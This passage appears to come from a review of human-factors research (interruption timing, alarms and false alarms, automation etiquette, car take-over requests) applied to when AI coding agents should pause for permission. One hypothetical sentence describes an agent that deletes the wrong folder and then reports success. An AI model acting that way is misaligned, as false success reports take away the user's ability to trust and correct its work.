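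According to work by Dzindolet and colleagues that Lee and See cite, people may begin by expecting automation to be perfect, or nearly so, and then stop using it when they find that it isn't. People were also more likely to reject help from an automated aid than from a human one, even though they said they preferred the automated aid. It is normal for a new colleague to ask where the test data is kept, but if the user expected an agent to know or find out, the same question may be the first sign that it falls short. A pause is not an error, though, and the theory doesn't settle whether users will treat it as one.

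### Alarms and silence

A warning system gives information both when it sounds and when it is silent. Researchers therefore distinguish compliance, which is responding to an alarm, from reliance, which is treating silence as a sign that no action is needed. The distinction grew out of an experiment by Meyer (2001), in *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*. In *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004), Meyer analysed how people ought to respond and concluded that compliance should depend only on how often an alarm is right, and reliance only on how often silence is right.

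The same analysis applies to permission prompts if compliance means examining the action before answering. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, of which the user would refuse 20 on examination. The agent asks before 200 actions, including 18 of the 20. Then 9% of prompts concern an action the user would refuse, and 99.75% of actions without a prompt are acceptable. If the agent instead asks before 400 actions and catches 19 of the 20, those figures become 4.75% and 99.83%. The extra 200 prompts catch one more bad action, but each prompt is about half as likely to concern a bad action.

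People do not keep reliance and compliance as separate as Meyer's analysis recommends. Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance in an Aided Visual Scanning Task* (2012), had students search blurred images for a digit with the help of red and green cues. Students relied on the green cues when the red cues were right 95% of the time, but not when the red cues were right only 75% of the time, although the green cues were equally accurate in both cases. Changing the accuracy of the green cues had no detectable effect on compliance with the red ones, but that comparison included only thirty people and may have been too small to detect a modest effect.

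If the result carries over to agents, needless prompts would make users more suspicious of the steps an agent takes without asking. It may not, because the students learned after every image whether the cue had been right, while a developer who approves a command often never finds out whether the prompt was necessary.

### Conversation and manners

*Grounding in Communication* (1991), by the psychologists Herbert Clark and Susan Brennan, describes how people in conversation establish that they have understood each other, a process called grounding. After one person says something, the other shows that they have understood, for example with a nod or a fitting reply, or reveals a gap by asking a clarifying question. They continue until both believe that the listener has understood well enough for their current purposes. People need more confirmation when a misunderstanding would be serious,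 so they repeat back a telephone number but not a remark about the weather. They also try to keep their combined effort low.

A developer who types "clean up the project" and sees the agent begin has little evidence that it understood. If the agent first asks whether the test data should stay, the developer's answer clears up one possible misunderstanding before it does any damage. Grounding theory therefore favours asking early, while a misunderstanding is still easy to repair. Memory for goals often favours asking early too, because the developer still has the job in mind. When the doubt arises later, grounding theory favours asking before the agent builds more work on a wrong assumption, whereas memory for goals favours waiting until the developer reaches a breakpoint.

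Applying Clark and Brennan's work on people to machines relies on earlier research, cited by Lee and See, which found that people respond to computers socially in many of the ways they respond to each other. Miller argues that people apply the etiquette they have learned with other people to any complex, partly unpredictable machine that acts with some independence. In 2000, Miller complained that adaptive software too often behaved like a small child, interrupting to show off what it could do and carrying on after it had stopped being useful.

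Etiquette in this sense includes "face", a person's wish to have their will and interests treated as important. An interruption threatens face because it puts something else ahead of what the person has chosen to do. The interrupter can make up for this by being polite, for example by giving a reason or waiting for a suitable moment. People should therefore find the same prompt more acceptable from an agent that explains why it has stopped than from one that just demands an answer.

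Miller's work on an assistant for helicopter pilots gives some support to both ideas. Pilots found early versions far too eager to help. Miller and colleagues had noticed that crews spent nearly a third of their time discussing plans and intentions, so they added a simple interface that showed the assistant's intent and let pilots instruct it. Performance seems to have improved, and pilots' acceptance improved more. But this is a designer's account of one project, and greater acceptance does not show that the pilots knew better when to rely on the assistant. Lee and See warn that good manners can lead people to infer abilities a machine doesn't have.

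### Four predictions about an agent that pauses

Trust depends partly on performance, and people expect automation to be nearly perfect, so they may take an agent's pause as a sign of incapacity and trust it less. The effect should be strongest when the user considers the question easy or expected the agent to finish alone, and when the pause comes early. It could then last, because a user who trusts the agent less after an early pause may give it less work and so have fewer chances to see it succeed.

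The process and purpose bases support the opposite prediction, that people trust the agent more because the pause shows that it stops when it reaches its limits. This happens only if the user can see why the agent stopped. A developer who notices that the agent edits files freely but asks before deleting anything can reasonably predict what it will do next. *The influence of distraction and driving context on driver response to imperfect collision warning systems* (Lees and Lee, 2007) reports a similar contrast in a driving simulator, where unnecessary but understandable alarms fostered trust and apparently random ones reduced it.

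A user who believes that an agent asks when it is likely to be wrong has a reason to check less when it doesn't ask. Checking less is wise only to the extent that the agent's pauses match the risks. If the agent decides when to ask using confidence estimates as poor as those Kaddour and colleagues found, its silence is weak evidence that an action is safe, and a user who is reassured by it will trust the agent too much. A fixed rule, such as asking before every deletion, avoids this problem, but the absence of a question then shows only that the agent isn't deleting anything.

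If an agent often pauses when nothing is at stake, people are likely to approve its requests without reading them. Meyer's analysis implies this because people have little reason to comply with a prompt that is rarely right. Trust and use also reinforce each other, since every approval that turns out well is a reason to look less closely at the next request. According to the memory for goals theory, reading a request also takes effort, because people have to recover the context of the agent's job while keeping track of their own. But people may not stop responding altogether. In Meyer's 2001 experiment, students kept responding to warnings that were not valid, even though they partly adjusted to how accurate the warnings were.

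Some inattention is reasonable. Lee and See point out that an operator who checks a reliable system only occasionally may be balancing the effort of checking against the chance of a failure well. The danger is that users who get used to approving harmless prompts without reading them will do the same when the agent asks to delete the test data.

Finally, when an agent asks a question and gets an answer, people may feel understood and check its work less. This prediction comes from Clark and Brennan's theory of grounding, which holds that people in conversation move on once they have enough evidence of understanding. With an agent, moving on could mean leaving the result unchecked. The idea that people apply social manners to machines also supports the prediction. The developer who said to keep the test data has good reason to think the agent now understands that instruction, but no new reason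 to think it will write correct code. Grounding theory does not cover competence, so the reduction in checking is an inference from it. The predicted effect also depends on the user supplying some content, so it should be larger for a clarifying question than for a permission prompt that needs only a "yes".

### How to tell the predictions apart

Neither trust ratings nor approval rates can distinguish all four predictions. A researcher would also need to plant mistakes in the agent's work, some in actions it asks about and others in steps it takes without asking, and count how many of them people catch. The comparison group would use an equally accurate agent that never pauses, and its record of work would include the actions with planted mistakes.

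| Effect of the pause | Trust in the agent | Mistakes caught at prompts | Mistakes caught elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| People see incapacity | Lower | More | More |
| People see that it knows its limits | Higher | More | Fewer |
| People learn to approve without reading | Uncertain | Fewer | Uncertain |
| People feel understood | Higher | Uncertain | Fewer |

The predictions of lower and higher trust conflict, but both could be true of different parts of trust. After the same pause, a user might rate the agent as less able but more careful, and a single question about trust would average the two. Researchers should ask about ability and care separately. They could also vary whether the agent explains why it stopped, while keeping the difficulty of the question the same. A good explanation should raise trust if users are learning how the agent works, but make little difference if they are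 reacting only to the fact that it needed help.

An early pause might lower trust and later pauses might restore it, as the user learns when the agent stops and sees that it stops for good reasons. Testing this requires several pauses, because an experiment with only one would detect only the drop.

It is harder to distinguish a user who thinks the agent knows its limits from one who feels understood, because both should trust the agent more and check its work less. How much the first user checks should depend on whether the agent's past questions came at risky steps, while the second may check less after answering any question, even one about the colour of a button. If people who answered the button question then missed more errors in the agent's calculations, their increased trust would have little to do with evidence about the agent's ability.

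Careless approval has several possible causes, which call for different remedies. To test Meyer's explanation, a researcher could keep the number of prompts constant and vary the share that concern a real problem. People should read more carefully as that share rises if Meyer is right, but the improvement should be smaller if the number of prompts is what wears them down. Memory for goals implies that people will read more carefully when a prompt arrives at a breakpoint rather than in the middle of a sentence, and when it repeats the original request. A designer could therefore try to reduce careless approval by changing the timing and wording of prompts, without reducing their number.

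## Laboratory experiments on the timing and manner of interruptions

In a typical laboratory experiment on interruption, people work on a short computer task until a second task interrupts them. The experimenter varies when the second task appears and what it looks like, then compares people's speed, errors and mood. Most of these experiments predate AI agents. The interruption was usually a news item or an arithmetic problem unrelated to the main task, and few experimenters measured trust. The results are clearer about when a machine should interrupt than about how politely it should do so.

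### What an interruption costs

Bailey and Konstan (2006), in *On the need for attention-aware systems*, gave 50 students and working professionals six kinds of short task, such as adding four-digit numbers, counting words in a table and filling in a form. Each task took about half a minute. With two out of every three tasks, people also had to do an unrelated one, either choosing a title for a news summary or deciding whether to buy or sell a share.

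For half of the participants, the extra task opened in a window that covered the main task when they were about halfway through it. For the other half, it opened between main tasks, as soon as they had finished one. Both groups did the same amount of work, so only the timing differed.

In the group with mid-task interruptions, people needed 33.6 seconds for a main task interrupted by a news item and 32.2 seconds for one interrupted by a share decision, compared with 29.2 seconds for an uninterrupted one. These times exclude the extra task itself. The slowdown ranged from 3% for filling in a form to 27% for counting words. But the two groups did not differ in their average time on the main tasks, probably because people vary so much in speed that a loss of three or four seconds is hard to detect between groups.

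Errors differed much more. People interrupted mid-task made about two errors in every ten tasks, and people interrupted between tasks made about one. Surprisingly, the mid-task group did just as badly on the tasks they finished without interruption. Bailey and Konstan suggest that people who expect an interruption hold back some attention for it, or that an earlier interruption keeps interfering with later tasks. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right, but on either one, an agent that often asks questions also makes its user's work worse between the questions, an effect that the time spent answering doesn't measure.

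People also felt worse when the interruption came mid-task. On a scale from 1 to 25, where 7 meant "somewhat annoying" and 13 meant "annoying", they rated mid-task interruptions at 11.4 and interruptions between tasks at 7.3. The difference was large for adding and counting, which require people to keep a number in mind, and much less certain for the other four tasks. On an anxiety questionnaire scored from 20 to 80, scores rose over the session by 11.7 points in the group interrupted mid-task and by 6.3 in the group interrupted between tasks.

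Even between tasks, interruptions annoyed people more right after a hard task than after an easy one, and one participant described wanting a break first. If an agent detects that its user has just finished something difficult, it might do well to wait a little longer before asking.

People did the extra task about 15% faster when it interrupted them than when it came between tasks, perhaps because they were in a hurry to get back. The difference was not statistically reliable, and Bailey and Konstan did not score the answers, so we can't tell whether the faster answers were worse. This matters for permission prompts, because saving time has little value if a developer hurries through a prompt about deleting a folder.

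Other experiments found that interruptions speed up the main task. Bailey and Konstan discuss a 1999 study by Zijlstra and colleagues in which people edited documents at their own pace. Interrupted participants worked faster but became more anxious, possibly because they also had more work to do than those who weren't interrupted. In *The Cost of Interrupted Work* (2008), Mark, Gudith and Klocke similarly found that interrupted people finished office work sooner and did it equally well, but reported more stress, frustration, time pressure and effort. It made no difference whether the interruption concerned the same subject as the work.

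The instructions may explain the disagreement. Bailey and Konstan told everyone to work as fast as possible, which left little room to speed up. People who set their own pace can make up for lost time by trying harder, so records of finished work in an ordinary office might show no drop in output even if the interruptions are wearing people out. A company that judged its coding agent's prompts only by its developers' output could easily conclude that the prompts were harmless.

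### Choosing the moment

Bailey and Konstan compared interruptions in the middle of a task with interruptions between tasks, but most work has many smaller breakpoints. In *If Not Now, When?* (2004), Adamczyk and Bailey interrupted people at different moments within a task and found that the timing affected both their mood and their opinion of the system.

Iqbal and Bailey, in *Investigating the Effectiveness of Mental Workload as a Predictor of Opportune Moments* (2005), tried to predict the best moments to interrupt people. In earlier experiments they had measured people's pupils, which widen with mental effort, to find the most demanding steps of a task. They then had twelve people plan routes on a map, edit documents and sort emails into folders. Each person did each kind of task four times, once without interruption, once interrupted at a moment of low workload, once at a moment of high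 workload and once at a random moment.

When someone was editing a document, for example, the low-workload moment came after the last edit and before they opened the menu to save the file. The high-workload moment came after they had placed the cursor and before they typed the change. The interruption was a news article that needed a title. Afterwards, people rated how annoyed they were and how much the system had respected their task.

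| Moment of interruption | Resumption lag (seconds) | Annoyance | Respect |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1.26 | 4.02 |
| Low workload | 2.06 | 1.69 | 3.02 |
| High workload | 6.69 | 2.07 | 1.85 |
| Random | 5.66 | 2.35 | 2.17 |

People interrupted at a low-workload moment resumed the task about three times as fast as those interrupted at a high-workload moment, and they thought better of the system. They were also less annoyed, but the differences in annoyance were small enough to be due to chance.

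Interrupting people at random moments was about as bad as interrupting them at the worst ones. If that holds more generally, an agent that ignores what its user is doing will do about as much damage as one that deliberately picks bad moments. Even after a well-timed interruption, people rated the system as clearly less respectful than when it left them alone.

At 4.6 seconds per interruption, a developer who answers twenty prompts a day would save only about a minute and a half. Iqbal and Bailey accept that the timing of a single interruption may make no practical difference, but expect the benefits to add up over months. The change in people's opinion of the system seems more important here, because it is some of the most direct evidence that the timing of a pause can affect how people judge a system, even when the content is the same. However, people can feel that a system respects their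 work without trusting its ability, and Iqbal and Bailey did not measure whether people relied on the system differently.

Choosing the moment would also be harder for an agent. In this experiment, a researcher watched each person's screen and sent the interruptions by hand, at moments chosen beforehand for that task. A coding agent has a good deal of information about the project it is working on, but may have none about the email its user is writing in another window. It can detect breakpoints in its own work more easily, but interruptions should be timed to the user's. An agent that stops after finishing a step to ask about the next may interrupt its user in the middle of a sentence.

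However, the delays in both experiments lasted only a few seconds. A developer writing a short email will probably reach a breakpoint within a minute or two, so an agent that could detect the breakpoint would lose little time by waiting.

### Letting the user choose

The timing of an interruption doesn't have to be left to the machine. McFarlane's *Comparison of Four Primary Methods for Coordinating the Interruption of People in Human-Computer Interaction* (2002) tested the four methods on 36 people, who played a computer game that needed constant attention while small matching problems kept arriving.

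- **Immediate:** the problem appeared at once and people had to deal with it.
- **Negotiated:** the system announced that a problem was waiting, and people decided when to take it.
- **Mediated:** the system estimated how busy people were and chose the moment for them.
- **Scheduled:** problems came at fixed times that people could anticipate.

No arrangement was best on every measure. People did well overall when they could negotiate the timing of interruptions, but they sometimes left the matching problems for too long. When they had to respond immediately, they dealt with them promptly but made more mistakes and were less effective overall. McFarlane therefore favoured negotiation, except where even small delays matter.

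A permission prompt suits negotiation better than most interruptions do, because nothing happens to the folder until the developer answers. Negotiation works badly when the agent can do nothing else in the meantime and the developer forgets the question. It is useless when the response can't be delayed, as when an automated car has to hand control back to its driver.

An agent could also collect its non-urgent questions and ask them together every half hour, when the user expects them. This would interrupt the user less often, but the agent may do a lot of work based on a wrong guess before the user has a chance to correct it.

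Mediation depends on estimating how busy people are, which the personal models of Horvitz and Apacible did only moderately well. This limits an arrangement that otherwise sounds the most considerate, since it leaves users alone until the right moment.

### Holding messages back

The Communications Scheduler, a mediated system for soldiers on foot, used more direct measurements. Dorneich, Ververs and colleagues modelled it on a good administrative assistant (*Considering Etiquette in the Design of an Adaptive System*, 2012). Sensors recorded the wearer's brain activity and heartbeat, and a computer in a backpack used these data to classify the wearer's workload as high or low. In tests with people on the move, the classification had been right 70–95% of the time.

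When workload was high, the system sent low-priority radio messages to a handheld screen as text. High-priority messages still came over the radio, with a louder warning tone. Even after workload fell, the system kept diverting messages until the wearer had read the waiting ones and pressed a button, because a spoken message might confuse someone who had missed the earlier ones.

Dorneich and colleagues tested the system outdoors with eight men who had no military experience. Each man played a platoon leader walking a familiar route. He counted the civilians, enemies and friendly soldiers reported by radio, tracked three squads so he could order the right one forward, and solved arithmetic problems on the handheld screen. In the busy trials, 8.7 messages arrived per minute, and some were low-priority reports about the wider situation. At the end of each busy trial, he answered three questions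 about those reports.

With the scheduler available, the men kept more accurate counts and gave more accurate orders in the busy trials. They also responded to the arithmetic problems in 3.8 seconds instead of 8.6, although with so few people this difference could have been due to chance. In the less busy trials, the scheduler made little difference.

They answered 30% of the questions about the wider situation correctly without the scheduler and none with it. The reports were on the handheld screen the whole time, but the men chose not to read them. A recording fault left scores for only five of the eight men, so the exact figures mean little. Still, the score of zero suggests that busy people did not return to messages they could safely ignore.

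Dorneich and colleagues report that in earlier work, a system that scheduled messages for when people were ready to take them in doubled how much they understood. The two results may be compatible, because waiting until someone can listen is different from putting a message where they have to go and find it, even though a designer could describe both as avoiding an interruption.

This difference matters for AI agents because an agent can often avoid interrupting by making an assumption and recording it. Suppose the coding agent decides that the test data is out of date and mentions this in a long summary of its work. A busy developer may never read that line. If the agent instead leaves the data alone and waits to ask until the developer is free, it still gets an answer.

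Another difficulty is that an agent would have to judge for itself which questions matter, whereas Dorneich and colleagues labelled every message as high or low priority before the experiment began. The agent's mistakes would be hard to notice, since the user is least likely to see the questions that it has wrongly classified as unimportant.

### Whether good manners earn trust

*Trust and Etiquette in High-Criticality Automated Systems* (2004), by Raja Parasuraman and Christopher Miller, tested whether good manners make people trust a machine more. Participants diagnosed engine faults in a simulated aircraft with help from an automated adviser that was either patient or impatient, and either more or less reliable. According to Guyton's summary in *The Impact of Automation Etiquette on User Performance and Trust* (2021), the sixteen participants, some of them pilots, performed better with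 the patient adviser and trusted it more. They did nearly as well with a patient adviser that was 60% reliable as with an impatient one that was 80% reliable.

Good manners seemed to make up for unreliable advice. Participants trusted the polite adviser more and also diagnosed faults better, which extra trust in a poor adviser would not explain. An increase in trust alone would have been worrying, because an adviser that is wrong 40% of the time doesn't deserve more trust for being pleasant.

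A more likely explanation is that the impatient adviser got in participants' way. *Could you be a little nicer?*, a follow-up study with unmanned vehicles, describes the bad manners in the 2004 experiment as repeated interruptions. People who can finish one step before the next piece of advice arrives may diagnose faults better regardless of what they think of the adviser. If so, much of the benefit came from timing, and the result is evidence about when to interrupt, like those of Bailey and Konstan.

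Guyton's own experiment, at Clemson University, changed the wording without adding interruptions. Guyton tested 208 undergraduates online and excluded four for very low scores. Half of the students played a taxi dispatcher and had ten seconds to match the closest taxi and customer on a map. The others did the same task with a military theme, matching friendly and enemy units. An automated aid listed possible pairs, either in no particular order or ranked from best to worst, and was correct in 80% or 60% of cases. Each person completed 200 rounds.

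After each round, the software commented on the person's choice. The polite version praised correct answers and apologised when it reported a mistake. The rude version confirmed correct answers curtly and blamed people for their mistakes, for example telling a dispatcher they had cost the company the fare. The software had no name, face or voice.

Politeness had no effect on overall trust. The average trust rating was between 222 and 225 out of 400 for each of the four combinations of wording and theme. People trusted the more reliable aid more than the less reliable one (232 against 214 on average), and a ranked list more than an unsorted one (238 against 209).

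Guyton nevertheless considers the prediction that politeness raises trust partly supported, because people in the polite condition scored higher on one of the four questions, averaging 66.7 out of 100 versus 62.8. That question asked how confident they were that they could do the task without the aid, and it isn't obvious that such self-confidence should count as trust in a machine.

Rudeness had unexpected effects on behaviour. In the taxi version, people who got rude comments chose correctly 68.9% of the time, compared with 64.3% for those who got polite ones. When the aid ranked the options, people in the rude condition also said they relied on it more, with an average rating of 59.8 out of 100, compared with 53.0 in the polite condition. Perceived workload was about 5% higher with rude comments. Rudeness seems to have changed how people worked without changing how much they trusted the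 aid.

The better scores may have come from clearer feedback, because the rude comments were also shorter and appeared in red when people made a mistake. Guyton suggests other explanations, such as extra pressure or a wish to beat an unpleasant machine. The statistical tests also seem to have treated each person's four blocks of rounds as if they came from different people, which makes small differences between the groups look more certain than they are. That problem does not affect the finding of no difference in overall trust.

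A later Clemson paper, *The role of automation etiquette and task-criticality on performance, workload, automation reliance* (2024), reports much the same pattern. Bad manners increased people's reliance on the aid and their automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when it is wrong. Performance improved with the most capable aid, which ranked the options and was right 80% of the time, but workload rose and people became less sure of themselves. The two works share a design, so they may not be independent evidence.

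More reliance helped with that aid because its first suggestion was right 80% of the time, while people with ranked lists averaged only 72%. Always taking the first suggestion from the aid that was right 60% of the time would have made people less accurate. There is no sign that rudeness helped anyone distinguish good suggestions from bad ones, so it is not a good way to get people to rely on a machine more wisely.

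On this evidence, polite wording does not raise trust beyond what reliability has earned, at least for software with no personality. Good timing might, if timing is what made the difference in the engine-fault experiment. For a coding agent, this suggests spending less effort on friendly phrasing and more on not asking at a bad moment. These experiments did not test the more promising suggestion from the theory of etiquette, that a prompt is more acceptable when it gives a reason. Guyton's comments came after people had already made their choice, and gave no reason for an interruption.

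### A programming assistant that offers help unasked

Pu and colleagues' *Assistance or Disruption?* (2025) introduced Codellaborator, an AI programming assistant that decides when to offer help based on activity in the code editor. Eighteen people each programmed with three versions. The first responded only when asked. The second also offered help on its own initiative. The third did too, but showed where it was active in the editor and kept its messages close to the relevant code.

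An assistant that took the initiative made people more efficient than one that waited for a request, but it also disrupted their work. The visible signs of activity in the third version reduced the disruption and made people more aware of what the assistant was doing. These signs may have helped by giving the kind of warning that memory for goals theory predicts is useful, or simply by making the assistant more predictable.

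The experiment also raised concerns about whether people still felt in control, whether the code felt like theirs and how well they understood it. Understanding matters particularly for reliance, because a developer who finishes sooner but understands less of the code is less able to check what the assistant does next.

Codellaborator's offers are more like LookOut's offer to open the calendar than like a permission prompt. The assistant was also working on the same code as the person, who already had the context in mind, unlike a developer who has turned to email. Visible signs of progress might help that developer too if they appear outside the agent's window, but this experiment did not test that.

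### Short tasks and student volunteers

Controlled experiments are good at isolating causes. Bailey and Konstan changed only when the extra tasks appeared, so the additional errors and annoyance must come from the timing and not from the extra work. The choice of participants matters less for some results than for others. There is little reason to think that students forget an interrupted sum fundamentally differently from engineers, but practice may well change how quickly people resume.

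These results are harder to apply to trust, which involves having something to lose. A student who earns course credit by dispatching imaginary taxis loses nothing when the aid is wrong. Guyton's participants were supposed to press a button whenever a certain name appeared in a small panel at the edge of the screen, but on average they did so only 10% of the time. They may have been too busy to notice the name, or, alone at home, they may not have thought it was worth the trouble. A developer might miss or ignore an agent's discreet notification for either reason, but the two problems would need different remedies.

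The tasks were also very short. Bailey and Konstan's participants left a half-minute task for about twenty seconds, so they never had to recall the details of a job they had given to a machine an hour before. They dealt with only twelve interruptions in about an hour, whereas approval fatigue may take hundreds of prompts to develop. People's opinion of a well-timed system could also improve with familiarity or worsen as the novelty wore off.

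Laboratory experiments may understate how interruptions affect people who are already overloaded. Dorneich and colleagues found it very difficult to overload participants in a computer simulation, where thirty or more characters had to be shooting at a participant before other tasks suffered. When soldiers moved through a mock town and fired soap bullets at each other, fewer than three simultaneous tasks were often enough to overload them.

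The timing experiments by Bailey and Konstan and by Iqbal and Bailey also required participants to deal with each interruption as soon as it appeared, whereas a developer can ignore an agent's prompt or approve it without reading it. The interruptions were unrelated tasks, so participants had no harmful action to approve or refuse. Participants resumed their work faster after a well-timed interruption, but these experiments don't show whether a well-timed prompt makes a developer more likely to notice that the folder contains the only copy of the test data.

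## Experiments on alarms and on automated cars that hand back control

Experiments on alarms and automated cars come closer to an agent's pause than the timing experiments do, which interrupted people with news items and arithmetic problems that were of no use to them. An alarm, or an automated car's request that its driver take over, may concern a real danger in the task at hand. Researchers also record how people respond to these signals, and those who study cars often ask about trust. However, cars and cockpits put people under a time pressure that users of a coding agent seldom feel.

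### Why most alarms about rare dangers are false

Suppose that 1 in 1,000 of a coding agent's actions is dangerous. A detector checks every action and prompts the user when it finds signs of danger. It catches 99% of the dangerous actions and wrongly flags 5% of the safe ones. Over 100,000 actions, the user gets

100 × 0.99 = 99 true alarms

99,900 × 0.05 = 4,995 false alarms

The share of alarms that are true is 99 / (99 + 4,995), or about 2%.

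This happens even though the detector is good, because the base rate, the share of all actions that are dangerous, is low. There are 999 safe actions for every dangerous one, so a small error rate on the safe actions produces far more alarms than near-perfect detection of the dangerous ones.

If the agent prompted the user before every action, only 0.1% of the prompts would concern dangerous actions. The detector raises that share nearly twentyfold and misses one dangerous action in 100. If the user needs ten seconds to examine a prompt, checking every action would take 278 hours, while checking only the detector's alarms would take 14 hours. But the user would still see about fifty false alarms for each real one.

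For half of the alarms to be true, the detector would have to flag only about 0.1% of safe actions instead of 5%. With the same detector, fewer false alarms usually mean more misses. Suppose a stricter setting catches 80% of dangerous actions and flags 0.5% of safe ones. About 14% of its alarms would be true, but it would miss 20 dangerous actions instead of one.

The stricter setting could be safer even though it catches fewer dangerous actions. A user who examines all of its alarms stops 80 dangerous actions. To stop more than 80 with the more sensitive setting, the user must examine at least 81% of more than 5,000 alarms. The choice between the settings therefore depends on how false alarms change people's behaviour.

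### False alarms and misses in the laboratory

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, compared false alarms with misses. Thirty-two students used a joystick to keep a drifting target in place while they watched a gauge at the bottom of the screen. They had to press a key when the gauge's value left a safe range, which changed every 30 seconds. The gauge was deliberately hard to read. The value left the range in half of the 80 scored trials, and the screen flashed green or red after each trial to show whether the student had been right.

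One group had no help, and the other three had an automated aid that spoke a word when it detected a failure. The aid was perfect for one of these groups. For another, it caught all 40 failures but gave 32 false alarms. For the last, it gave no false alarms but missed 32 failures. Both faulty aids were right in 60% of trials. The researchers told students which kind of mistake to expect.

| Aid | Alarms that were true | Silences that were justified | Average time to report a failure (seconds) |
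|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.82 |
| Perfect | 100% | 100% | 0.42 |
| Prone to false alarms | 56% | 100% | 1.91 |
| Prone to misses | 100% | 56% | 0.88 |

Students with the false-alarm aid were slower than students with no aid and worse at telling failures from normal readings. They accepted 93% of the true alarms, apparently after checking the gauge themselves. The false alarms had made them more suspicious, but they still accepted 35% of the false ones.

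Misses had a narrower effect. Students whose aid missed failures responded to its alarms as fast as students with the perfect aid, which made sense because those alarms were always true. They watched the gauge more closely when the aid was silent, and agreed with only 5% of its misses.

False alarms reduced the students' reliance as well as their compliance, although according to Meyer's analysis they should affect only how people respond to alarms. Students with the false-alarm aid knew that it never missed a failure, so they could have ignored the gauge until the aid sounded an alarm. But they tracked less accurately even before any alarm. Their average tracking error was 243, compared with roughly 100 to 130 for students with a perfect aid or none. Students whose aid missed failures had an average error of 182, but the difference between 182 and 243 could be due to chance. Unreliable red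 cues also reduced both reliance and compliance in the experiment by Wiczorek and colleagues.

Dixon and colleagues offer three possible reasons. First, the false-alarm aid spoke in 72 trials and the miss-prone aid in eight, so the number of alarms may have been distracting. Second, false alarms are easier to notice than misses and may make the whole system seem faulty. Third, students may have kept glancing at the gauge to be ready for the next alarm. The experiment can't distinguish between these reasons. If distraction was the problem, quieter prompts would be better for an agent, but if false alarms made the system seem faulty, the agent would need to give fewer needless prompts, however quiet they were.

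Other results are more mixed. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, pilots complied less with a traffic alert as it gave more false alarms, but they did better at their other task. A system that gives more false alarms usually misses less, so the pilots may have felt free to look away from the traffic display while it was silent. The students with the false-alarm aid did not take advantage of this.

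Even the worst aid in Dixon's experiment was right in 56% of its alarms. If only 2% were right, as in the example above, checking an alarm would rarely reveal a real problem, and people might stop checking instead of checking more slowly. Such low rates are hard to study in experiments because a participant would have to sit through hundreds of alarms to get a few real ones.

### Air traffic controllers who did not ignore true alerts

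Air traffic controllers live with false alarms for years. A conflict alert warns them that two aircraft may come closer together than the rules allow. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, examined the radar tracks around 497 such alerts at five facilities. They looked for the "cry wolf" effect, in which people who have had many false alarms ignore true ones or respond late.

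Overall, 47% of the alerts were false. Facilities with a higher share of false alerts had no more missed or late responses to true alerts, and no more cases of aircraft flying too close together. Controllers had often begun to act before the alert.

That early action probably explains much of the result. Controllers watch the traffic themselves, and the alert is a backup to their own judgment. They can tell within moments whether it is true, often because they have already seen the problem. A false alert causes them little trouble and gives them little evidence about whether to take the next one seriously.

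The comparison covered only five facilities, so a modest cry-wolf effect could have gone undetected. Also, just over half of the alerts were true, so controllers had good reason to keep paying attention.

In other records, useful alerts are much rarer. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62% of conflict alerts and 91% of low-altitude warnings at en-route facilities were nuisances. They based the estimates partly on how often and when controllers responded, so a true alert that a controller wrongly ignored might have counted as a nuisance. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) reports that experts reviewed 315 conflict alerts from eleven months in an upper airspace in West Africa and judged 313 of them false. Fewer than 1% of that system's alerts were true,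 which is worse than the imaginary detector.

A low response rate does not by itself show that controllers have stopped caring. *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* found that controllers did not respond to most alerts, but many alerts were very brief, and doing nothing is the right response to a false alert. To find a cry-wolf effect, researchers have to look at true alerts separately, as Wickens and colleagues did. For permission prompts, the informative figure is likewise how often users approve actions they should reject.

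### Where a permission prompt resembles an alarm

Most permission prompts interrupt someone over an action that turns out to be harmless, just as most alarms about rare dangers turn out to be false. To that extent, the same false-alarm calculations apply to both.

But unlike alarms, many prompts don't indicate danger. When Claude Code asks before a harmless command in Manual mode, it has applied a rule correctly, so the user may find the prompt pointless without concluding that the agent has poor judgment. A prompt is more like an alarm when a detector triggered it or the agent chose to ask, because the user can then blame the detector or the agent if the prompt was needless. Prompts can also be useful when there is no danger, because they let the user refuse a harmless action and have something done differently.

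Alarms and prompts also differ in which response is careless. A pilot who ignores an alarm leaves the danger in place, but ignoring a prompt leaves the folder untouched, so the developer's risky response is a quick "yes". In Dixon's experiment, false alarms slowed the students down, which counted against them, but a developer who took an extra second to check the facts would be using the prompt as intended.

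People who answer permission prompts seem to check less, but the students checked more, probably because they could read the gauge in a second or two, learned after every trial whether they had been right, and had a bonus that depended on it. A developer may need several minutes to find out what is in a folder and may never learn that an approval was a mistake. Controllers had a similar advantage to the students, since they could compare each alert with the traffic on their screens. The alarm research therefore suggests that people can stay careful despite many false alarms if they can quickly check each alarm against their own evidence. A prompt that listed the folder's contents and the date of its last backup would give the developer some of that evidence.

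### How a car hands back control

When an automated car is about to reach its limits, it issues a take-over request, a signal that the driver must start driving. The request usually combines a sound with a message on the display. With partial automation, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road constantly. With conditional automation, the driver may play a game or watch a video until the car issues a request.

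Researchers distinguish known limits, which are part of the design, from malfunctions. For example, a car that can drive itself only on motorways can detect an approaching exit and warn the driver. A malfunction is an unexpected error in conditions the car should be able to handle, and it may come without warning. Similarly, a coding agent that stops because it lacks permission to publish a report has reached a limit, while one that deletes the wrong folder and then reports success has malfunctioned.

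*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies of how long drivers take to resume control. Average times ranged from 0.87 seconds, for braking at a bright red stop sign, to 19.8 seconds, when drivers had a 60-second countdown. Drivers took over sooner when the situation was urgent, when the request included a sound or vibration, and when they had already done a take-over in the same experiment. They were slower if they were holding a device or looking at something other than the road. Age made no consistent difference.

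The drivers given a countdown had a minute and saw no reason to hurry, so their long average doesn't show that they needed 20 seconds. Zhang and colleagues call for more research on this difference between what drivers can do and what they are motivated to do. They also cite a review of eleven studies in which drivers with more time responded more slowly but took over better. According to that review, less than seven seconds is too short for a fully distracted driver.

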